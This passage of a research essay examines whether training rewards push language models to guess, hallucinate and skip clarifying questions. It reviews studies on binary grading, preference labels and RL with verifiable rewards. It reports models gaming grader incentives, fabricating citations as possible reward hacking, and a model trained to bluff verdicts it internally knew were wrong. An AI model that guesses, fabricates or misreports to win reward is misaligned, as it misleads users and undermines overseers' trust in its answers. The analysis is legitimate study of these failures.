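Even if each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. The premises are also worth testing separately because models may still commit to an answer too soon even if one premise is false. For instance, even if no reward discouraged clarifying questions, models might commit too soon because the example conversations they imitate rarely contain such questions.

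The premise about rewards would be in doubt if the judges and reward models used in preference optimization ranked a good clarifying question above a confident guess. It would also be in doubt if developers commonly made automatic graders subtract enough points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Training sets in which every question has one clear answer are harder to classify. They contain no unclear requests, so they don't penalize a model for asking about one, but they also give it no reason to learn to ask.

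To test whether rewards change behaviour, researchers can compare the same model before and after a training stage. If the trained model asks for clarification and abstains on unclear requests at least as often as before, that counts against the premise. A drop in asking would support the premise only weakly, since training can also make a model better informed, and a model whose p has risen from 0.6 to 0.95 should ask less. The fairest test uses questions where more knowledge could not raise p, such as which Giants a stranger means.

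A model rewarded for guessing in mathematics might guess there and still ask for a travel date before booking a flight. Guessing would then be a local habit, which would count against the claim that the change spreads. If a model settled on answers early but did not resist later evidence, the parallel with people would fail, though users would still get premature answers. If a model ignored even severe penalties for error, its behaviour would be more dangerous but less like a human need for closure, which weakens when mistakes have serious consequences.

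Researchers could test the other explanations for a premature answer by removing them one at a time. They could give a model the plausible readings, tell it how likely each one is, and say how bad a wrong answer or an extra question would be. If the model then asked whenever asking was the better choice, its earlier mistakes would have come from lacking one of these facts, with no bias left to explain. If it still answered too soon, it might be biased toward answering or bad at combining the numbers. Including cases where answering is the right choice would help separate these two explanations, because a model that only calculates badly should also ask needless questions.

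### Whether a model can need closure

Brizi's (2020) encyclopedia entry *Need for Closure* repeats Kruglanski and Webster's explanation that "need" here means "a motivated tendency or proclivity rather than a tissue deficit", so it is not a bodily need like hunger. The entry does say, however, that people feel bad when they can't get closure and good when they can. Nobody has established whether a language model feels anything like this, and counting its clarifying questions wouldn't establish it either.

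Some theories of desire don't require feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several of them to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. According to dispositionalists, a system has beliefs and desires if it is disposed to behave like something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask whether the system's behaviour makes sense as rational if we attribute beliefs and desires to it. On either theory, a model could in principle have a desire for closure, though anyone who thinks desire requires feeling would disagree.

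David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute with the term "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding desire. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers offers this as a stipulated definition, not as a theory of what desires are. The definition is broad enough that a robot vacuum cleaner could be said to have a quasi-desire for a clean floor. Attributing a quasi-desire for closure to a model is therefore informative only if it predicts something that attributing a simple habit would not.

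A habit of giving short, definite answers and a motive like the human desire for closure predict different behavior. The habit should produce such answers whether or not the answer is easy to find. A model with the motive would keep searching while it had no answer, stop as soon as it found one, and use whatever means each task offered. Researchers can test for this difference without deciding what a model feels.

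The question of whether training encourages premature closure is simpler and doesn't require the model to have a motive. A user who gets an answer about the wrong team is equally misinformed whether a motive or a habit produced it.

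## Whether training rewards favour an answer over an open question

In the question about the Giants, where there was a 60% chance that the user meant baseball, answering was worth 0.2 to the user, asking 0.9 and abstaining 0. A training reward favours committing if it scores answering above asking even when, as here, asking is worth more to the user. Automatic graders clearly do this. Human preference labels plausibly do too, but the evidence is less direct.

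### Binary grading

Under binary grading, an answer about the baseball team scores 0.6 on average. "Which Giants?" is the most useful reply, but it scores 0, the same as "I don't know", which is the least useful.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made the best-known argument that such scoring encourages guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument starts with pretraining, where nobody rewards decisiveness. Any language model can serve as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The mistakes of this classifier set a minimum for the model's own errors:

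error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, E is 364 and V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is negligible. Nothing about a stranger reveals their date of birth, so the classifier does badly and the model must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors and many admissions of ignorance. Some confident guessing therefore comes from imitating text, before any training that rewards answers.

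The second half of the argument covers why later training often fails to remove these guesses. Under binary grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even guessing "September 10" for a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Web search doesn't change this, since a search can fail and leave the model to guess. Careless grading increases the reward for guessing, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a grader accepted 5% of wrong answers, a guess with no chance of being right would still earn 0.05 points on average.

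This proof is about tests, which are not necessarily training rewards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is selection, in which developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their test scores, so a method that teaches a model to abstain can appear to make the model worse. The summary of a talk by Vempala, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, goes further, stating that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards well, where the grader supplies the reward. It doesn't follow for preference optimization, where the score depends on what the judges liked. Even a binary grader gives a model no incentive to guess if its guesses are always wrong, because guessing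 and abstaining both score 0.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how common binary grading is among ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so honestly admitting ignorance may still score lower than making up an answer.

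Penalising wrong answers can have a large effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher, but its error rate was 56 points higher, so any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini was also able to guess. When the prompt told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it left 1.5% of questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction.

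### Stating the penalty in the test

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty. In the 2025 version, each question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is 75%. This is the previous section's rule for when to answer, except that the examiner chooses the threshold first and sets the penalty to match. The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubrics" and mostly expresses the same incentive as a reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. When t is 75%, a model earns 0.75 by abstaining, so it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

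Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty for wrong answers because the right level of caution depends on it. A model suited to a penalty of 1 will answer too often if the penalty is 9, and no single model can be best for both unless the question indicates which applies.

The researchers tested a simple technique for reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the technique lowered all four models' scores, for instance from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised all four, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The technique was also worthwhile when the penalty was hidden, but stating the penalty made the models more careful even without the technique. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22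 once the question included the scoring rule for abstentions.

This experiment shows which scoring rules would make developers want a cautious model. It doesn't show what training on those rules would do, because the researchers didn't retrain any models. The technique also raised scores when the penalty was zero, but that result is less impressive because the researchers had altered the technique for that case so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

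Penalties solve only part of the problem when requests are ambiguous. The table compares scores in the Giants example, assuming the grader treats a clarifying question as a non-answer and no user can reply.

| Scoring | Answer for baseball | Ask "Which Giants?" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Binary grading | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 for errors | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
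| Penalty of 3 for errors | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing still has the highest expected score. A penalty of 3 removes the incentive to guess, but a helpful question then scores no higher than giving up. For the question to score higher, the grader would have to let the conversation continue. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover ambiguous requests. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so if a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones doesn't count as an error. Their proof therefore concerns missing knowledge, and extending it to unclear requests requires assuming that the answer key contains only one reading.

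### Replies to the argument

Later work has mostly built on the argument. *I-CALM* (2026), for example, applies the point about incentives by trying to encourage abstention without changing the model. The most thorough test is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which Naboulsi describes as an experimental complement to the argument. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models from successive training stages of three model families. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones.

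The more specific prediction failed, despite this apparently strong support. Some of the questions had a real but little-known source, and others had no correct source. A model can hardly retrieve a citation in either case, so inability alone should produce similar behaviour on both, while an incentive to fabricate should produce a difference. Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but the data did not show this with either twelve or fifteen models. The test could have missed a real effect, since its chance of detecting one of the expected size was 73% with twelve models and 83% with fifteen.

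Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has simply learned to follow instructions will also produce citations when asked for them, even if it has none. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to change the reward during training.

### Labels that stop after one reply

Preference optimization has no answer key, so whether it favours a question or an answer depends on how judges rank the two. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) both note that models ask few clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is because the usual way of collecting rankings puts questions at a disadvantage. Annotators, like the training program, judge a clarifying question before any user has replied to it, so a complete answer that presumes too much may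 look better than a question that has not yet helped anyone.

Clarifying questions could end up at a disadvantage even if they would help every user. Suppose 100 annotators compare an answer about baseball with a clarifying question, and 60 of them have baseball in mind while 40 have football. The 60 prefer the answer and the 40 prefer the question. A reward model trained on these labels will score the answer about 0.4 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. The question could have led all 100 to the right answer, but the rankings record only which reply each person preferred, not how strongly, so a useless answer counts no more heavily than the small delay of being asked a question.

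Showing annotators the rest of the conversation would not be enough to correct this. The 60 baseball fans would get the right answer either way and might still prefer to skip the question. So Zhang and colleagues also changed how they combined the judgments. In their double-turn labelling, each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next answer and judges whether it is the one they wanted. The method ranks the model's initial replies by the share of annotators who end up with the right answer. In the example, the direct answer satisfies 60% and the question up to 100%, so the question ranks higher. A tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

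Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators in their experiment. They took questions that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had already found one or more acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. Two readings therefore count equally even if almost everyone means one of them. For the driver who has been talking about pitchers, such labels would favour asking a clarifying question that isn't worth the interruption.

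Training three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma) on double-turn labels improved their answers by 4 to 5 points in F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones. Llama 2 scored 32.8, against 28.3 when an ordinary single-turn reward model supplied the rankings. The models in this comparison always asked a question, so the labels determined only which question they learned to ask. The result is evidence that single-turn labels are a poor guide to which questions are useful, but it doesn't show that they favour answers over questions.

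In a further experiment, the models could either ask a clarifying question or answer. After training on the new labels, the Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases, up from 12%. The rates for the other two models rose from about 40% to about 60%. Labels that take the next turn into account can therefore make a model ask far more often, although Zhang and colleagues did not train a matching model on single-turn labels to see whether its rate would fall.

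Asking more questions is an improvement only if the model asks them at the right time. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about 3% over existing methods in judging when to ask. They counted a decision to answer as correct when the question had one meaning and the model knew the answer. By that measure, the Llama 2 version was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice. But its decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choice. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues point out that their model sensibly avoids asking a question when it couldn't use the reply.

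The simulated users may also have been unusually informative. With Llama 2, always asking a clarifying question raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that had only one meaning and so needed no clarification. The program that wrote the users' replies had seen the right answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it outright, but the remaining replies could still have given strong hints.

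Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels from real annotators don't reflect a settled preference. The labelling task forces a choice, time pressure encourages snap judgments, and developers often filter out items on which annotators disagree. If annotators disagree about a reply because they read the request differently, that filter would remove the examples that could teach a model to ask what the user meant. This is an inference from how the filter works. Nobody has measured the effect for ambiguous requests, and the paper's data concern other topics, including ratings of harm.

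### Reward models and stated confidence

It is easier to test whether reward models score confident answers higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats a common claim that these models inherit human annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues had already tested part of this claim in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of responses, one better than the other, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They added a line to each response with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), along with an instruction that explained the scale.

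When two responses differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better response a low one, the models favoured the worse response much more often than before. Such a reward model rewards confidence whether or not it is justified, so it raises the scores of confident errors instead of penalising them.

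Confidence scores at the end of replies are an artificial signal that ordinary preference data rarely include. A model that scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" might still score a good clarifying question above a guess. The models in the experiment also date from 2023 and 2024. Leng and colleagues nevertheless showed that the bias affects training and can be corrected. They retrained a reward model to reward high confidence on the better responses and low confidence on the worse ones. A version of Llama 3 trained with this reward model had 6.4 points less calibration error on a set of school mathematics problems than one trained in the usual way, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

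Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the reply without its confidence statement, a is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply is one point better than average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it is one point worse than average, the effects are reversed. A model trained this way gains from admitting doubt about a bad answer. It still has to give an answer, though, so the method corrects overconfidence and leaves the choice between answering and asking alone.

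Citations are a newer example of a surface feature that a careless judge could reward. Naboulsi trained a preference model on the visible features of citations, without information about whether the cited works existed. The model preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, and further analysis traced this to the number of citations. Naboulsi built the model as a demonstration, so the result doesn't establish that developers' reward models make the same mistake.

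### A reward that penalizes hedging

Some developers penalize uncertain language on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long descriptions of images. A second model, the judge, compares each description with a reference, checks every difference against the image and counts the errors. The first model could lower its error count by writing that an awning is "possibly" green or that a sign is "red or orange". The judge is therefore instructed to count hedging as an error whenever the image supports a definite statement. This is reasonable by the definition in the previous section, since hedging gains nothing when the model can see the colour.

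A second penalty is harder to defend. It multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × (number of vague phrases − free allowance))

whenever the number exceeds the allowance, which grows with the length of the description. If c were 0.1, five phrases too many would cut the reward by about 39%. The purpose is to stop the model from hedging systematically, and the allowance leaves room for occasional doubt. But the count takes no account of the image. A photograph taken in fog may justify ten expressions of doubt, and the model would earn more by dropping some of them and committing to details it can't make out. This is a clear case of a reward that favours commitment, though only for image descriptions, where there is no user to ask.

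The same experiments also produced a pressure in the other direction. When the judge gave each description only an overall score, the model learned to write much shorter descriptions, which contained fewer false statements but left out more of the picture. Rewards that penalize errors can thus teach a model to say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* added its hedging penalty partly because avoiding errors had become too easy.

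### Guidance and rewards for holding back

OpenAI reports that under its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarize the December 2025 version as a ranking: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Binary grading violates this ranking because it gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Penalties of 0.01 and 99 would both satisfy it, although a model should answer at 1% confidence under the first and only at 99% under the second. A developer could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still train a model that guesses almost every time.

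Anthropic penalises wrong answers in at least one evaluation. Its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Some tests also count declining to choose as the correct answer. In one example from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who planted the bomb. The description doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the model earns its point by choosing the option that says the answer can't be determined.

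Safety training rewards models for declining dangerous requests, which may give them practice in not answering. That practice may not help with ambiguity, because a model could learn to refuse to give instructions for making a weapon and still treat every question about the Giants as a question about baseball. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training as a whole has also reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

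GPT-5-mini is the strongest evidence that the pressure to guess can be overcome. It left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, compared with 3% for o4-mini, even though this lowered its accuracy on a test that developers often report. OpenAI's published figures don't identify which change in training was responsible, but the company evidently accepted a lower score to reduce errors.

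## Whether training makes models ask and abstain less

Maths problems with a missing number are a good way to test whether training makes models less likely to abstain. Suppose Suzanne's parents promise to donate $10 for the first kilometre she runs in a race and to double the amount for each further kilometre. If the race is 5 kilometres long, they will donate $310. If the problem doesn't give the length, even a model that is very good at maths can't work out the answer, and training should not make it less likely to point that out.

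### Training on problems that always have an answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used problems like this to test four models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models, three versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, were small even then, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They were trained on about 40,000 competition problems, all with known answers.

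For one of the tests, the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite similar problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. They checked the 246 problems in this test by hand. They also took 600 unanswerable maths problems and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", from other sources. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know.

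Song and colleagues report that after the standard training, every model declined a smaller share of the unanswerable questions on every test. The rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%. For one of the Qwen models, the rate fell from 30% to 8% on the maths problems from other sources. In a typical failure, the trained model was asked which number had been erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers. It was given the average of the rest but not where the run began. It assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

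The reward explains why training would push in this direction.

| Response | Reward on a solvable problem | Reward on an unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

Standard training includes only solvable problems, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, gets it wrong in 40% and says "I don't know" in the other 20%. Its average reward is 0.4. The training method compares each attempt's reward with a prediction of that average, so a right answer counts as 0.6 better than expected, while a mistake and "I don't know" both count as 0.4 worse. Half of the model's answers are right, so answering earns 0.5 on average, which is above its overall average. Training therefore makes answering more common and "I don't know" rarer, even though it also discourages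 mistakes.

Little held the models to their earlier habits. The penalty β for moving away from the starting model was only 0.001.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the reward itself, which the study of invented citations did not do. Their models chose between an attempt that a program could check, which paid r if it succeeded, and a reply that paid b without any check. If attempts succeed with probability p, an attempt is worth p × r on average. To a first approximation, the model should keep making attempts when

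p × r / b > 1.

In one setting, the attempts were answers to school maths problems and the unchecked reply was "I don't know". The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. If the reward for "I don't know" is half the reward for a right answer, the ratio is 1.4 and the model should go on answering. If it is 0.9 times the reward for a right answer, the ratio is 0.78 and the model should drift toward declining everything. Across seven sets of conditions, including this one, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving up its attempts. In some runs with a ratio just below 1, the model also kept making attempts, because training raised the success rate p quickly enough to push the ratio above 1.

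These experiments also show that a reward can change behaviour on problems where the change does harm. In another setting, two models judged whether short programs contained bugs and earned r for demonstrating one. When the ratio was 3, one model ended up calling only 45% of the correct programs correct, and the other 52%. The large reward for finding bugs had made them report bugs that weren't there. Something similar could explain the results of Song and colleagues. Training may make models more likely to answer solvable problems, and that change may carry over to problems with a missing number.

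Reinforcement learning can increase abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded declining unanswerable questions, and abstention rose during training. It also rose when Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. So there is good evidence, at least in small models, that rewards change how often a model commits to an answer, but whether it commits more or less often depends on what is rewarded.

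The size of the drop is less certain. Song and colleagues counted a refusal only if the answer box contained exactly "I don't know", so a model that wrote "the length of the race is not given" would have counted as failing to refuse. Most of the models also rarely refused to begin with, so their refusal rates could not fall far. Two of the four had no chat training, so they are a poor guide to how a finished assistant would change.

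The training contained only mathematics, so the fall on factual questions suggests that the effect can spread beyond the trained task. But the factual questions used the same answer box as the maths problems, and the models may just have learned that a prompt with an answer box always has an answer. A better test would use ordinary conversations in which a detail is missing.

### Reasoning models

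Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention in bigger models and on a wider range of questions, using 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. DeepSeek's R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3, the chat model it was built from. The other reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for its chat model, Qwen2.5.

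Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in abstention of 24 percentage points, which means the reasoning models abstained about a third less often than the models they were trained from. They were also 3 to 5 points more accurate on questions that had answers. Excessive caution in the original models can't explain the drop, because most models in the test rarely abstained when they should have answered. Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest.

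A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Errors that affected the original models and the reasoning models trained from them equally would make the measured drop in abstention too small. The judge could have exaggerated the drop only if it missed abstentions more often in the reasoning models' responses.

This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because neither R1 Distill nor s1.1 went through reinforcement learning. Their developers fine-tuned existing models on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The fine-tuned models may have picked up a habit that rewards had produced in the stronger model, or they may have learned from the examples that every problem has a solution. OpenAI's o1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, close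 to GPT-4o's 69%. The two OpenAI models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that reasoning training doesn't have to cause a large drop in abstention.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of models, most of them newer. The models included versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1, Falcon-H1 and Phi-4-mini. Half of the test questions came from Kirichenko and colleagues' collection, and the other half were school maths problems, some with a single quantity removed. In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that information might be missing and told it to stop and abstain if it was.

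In four of the six pairs, the ordinary chat model abstained correctly more often than it answered correctly. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the wider gap.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The gap is the difference between two success rates, and reasoning training raises the success rate on answerable questions, so the gap would widen even if abstention stayed the same. Some pairs also consist of two models that a developer trained separately from the same earlier model, rather than one model before and after a single training stage. The chat models' strong results still show that models of this size and generation can abstain well when a prompt tells them to look for missing information, so the reasoning models' failures are unlikely to be due to a lack of ability.

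### Stage by stage

Tülu 3 makes it possible to examine the training stages separately. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often two sizes of the model abstained when they should have.

| Stage completed | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Preference optimization | 53% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51% | 66% |

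Both models abstained more by the end of the training sequence. Preference optimization raised the abstention rate by 10 points at each size, whereas one would expect it to lower the rate if judges simply preferred definite answers.

Some of this rise may not be real restraint. The judge counts a reply with enough caveats as an abstention, and preference optimization tends to make replies longer, which leaves more room for caveats. Tülu's training data also included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and several of the test's question sets come from it. Still, these results make it hard to argue that preference optimization always pushes models to commit to an answer.

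The verifiable-reward stage lowered the rate by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Song and colleagues' result was in the same direction, but these drops are so small that a second training run might not reproduce them. Tülu 3 is also a mild test, since developers now do far more training at this stage. Nobody has published a similar stage-by-stage measurement for any of the strongest current models.

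The exception to these averages is questions that lack necessary context, such as one about a dose for a dog that omits the dog's weight. Tülu's training made abstention less common on these questions, and most of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any rewards were used. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example conversations contained few such questions. If nearly every example shows an assistant giving an answer, a model that imitates them will give answers too. Supervised fine-tuning, as well as reward-based training, can therefore make a model commit too readily.

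How individual examples produce this effect is still unclear, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the mechanism as underexplored. The paper traces abstention back to particular fine-tuning examples and compares three ways of acting on the influential ones: deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. If a few identifiable examples turn out to account for much of the loss of abstention, that would favour imitation as the explanation over a general bias toward answering.

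A model can also abstain more often and still become more confident in its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions in five model families and found 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence factual errors after tuning.

### Clarifying questions

Most of this evidence concerns abstention in a single reply. The best-known study of questions is an older paper, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). It used real conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or giving emotional support. A model was given the conversation up to one of that person's turns and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then checked the message for clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and plain acknowledgments such as "I see".

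GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used these moves far less often than people did. In the emotional-support conversations, about 3% of the human supporters' messages were clarifying questions, and none of the model's were. When someone said they had been cheated on and had ended the relationship, the human supporter asked whether the breakup was recent, while the model immediately offered sympathy.

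To find out where the difference came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten during preference optimization. They measured how closely each version agreed with people on when to ask a follow-up question, ask a clarifying question, or give an acknowledgment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect. Agreement fell as preference optimization went on, and its correlation with training progress was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions, and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

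The preference data offer a likely reason. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. This is more direct evidence than the arguments about single-turn labels that rankings disfavour questions. But the count included every question, even a polite "Is there anything else?", so it doesn't show that a judge would reject a useful clarifying question. The rankings were also synthetic, so they don't show what human judges prefer.

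The correlations describe agreement about where to ask, and the amount of asking changed less. In the Mistral model, the share of messages that were clarifying questions rose from 0.47% to 0.93% after preference optimization. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, and acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. Shaikh and colleagues also examined versions of Llama 7B trained on preference data from people. In those models, follow-up questions fell from about 15% of messages to 11% or 12%, depending on the training method. Clarifying questions fell slightly with one method and rose slightly with the other.

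The figures for clarifying questions are based on very few cases. There were 100 emotional-support conversations with at most 11 supporter messages each, so 0.47% is about five questions and 0.93% about ten. The ten versions saved during one training run are also not independent, since each was trained from the one before. The researchers started preference optimization from the version with the best agreement. Some of that agreement was probably luck, which could explain an initial fall in agreement but not a steady decline.

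The study's data support a modest decline in follow-up questions. They also show that two small models asked clarifying questions, such as which Giants a user means, at worse moments after preference optimization, but they don't show that the models asked fewer of them. Later researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions, as when Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite the study as evidence that preference optimization can reduce a model's ability to ask follow-up questions.

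Asking more often does not ensure that a model asks at the right times. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, above the human rate of 28%. But its agreement with people about when to ask a clarifying question fell slightly below chance.

### Whether the models still notice what is missing

A lower abstention rate could mean that the test misses the model's uncertainty, that the model no longer detects missing information, or that it detects the gap and answers anyway. Only the last would count as closure-seeking.

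There is a serious possibility that the scoring in Song and colleagues' experiment missed some expressions of doubt, because it relied on exact wording and an answer box. Missed doubts are a less likely explanation for the drop that Kirichenko and colleagues found, because their judge accepted any clear expression of doubt.

The written working of reasoning models suggests that they often detect missing information. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the working as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still finished with definite answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that on unanswerable questions, the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the working. A model might then assume a plausible figure for "a common number of students on a campus" and calculate from there. This resembles the premature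 closure that physicians describe, except that the model raises the alternative before dropping it.

Such working needs careful reading. The developers of s1.1 deliberately encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize itself, so some of the doubt it expresses may be a matter of style. Giving the judge the working also led it to count more abstentions on answerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues' figure covers unanswerable questions in general, so it may include cases where the model noted the gap early and did abstain in the end. Their prompt also told the models that information might be missing, which would encourage them to mention it early.

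Four of the reasoning models wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, so their unsupported answers did not simply come from stopping early. The 83 people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' comparison group took about equally long on both kinds. They also recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models, but their task was easier because they saw examples first and then chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". Reasoning at length and still giving an unsupported answer is consistent with the finding that people with a strong need for closure work harder when no easy answer is available. A model could also do this if it keeps calculating because its training problems always had a solution.

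Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general prompt describing when a model should not answer directly. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models with little rise in unnecessary abstentions, so training had evidently not removed the ability to abstain. The prompt could have worked either by helping the models detect the problem or by indicating that abstaining was acceptable.

Bottman and Oblomkov came closest to separating these explanations by looking inside a model. They trained it on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and rewarded it for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. When this reward was high enough, the model made the claim on nearly every puzzle. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to read the right verdict from the model's internal activity. After training,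 the same classifier could still identify which conclusions followed. The model therefore still had the information it needed, and gave the wrong verdict because the reward had favoured it. The model had only 3 billion parameters and the reward was designed to encourage bluffing, so ordinary training may not produce such a clear gap between the information inside a model and its answers.

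## Calibration and hedging: whether stated certainty matches what the model knows

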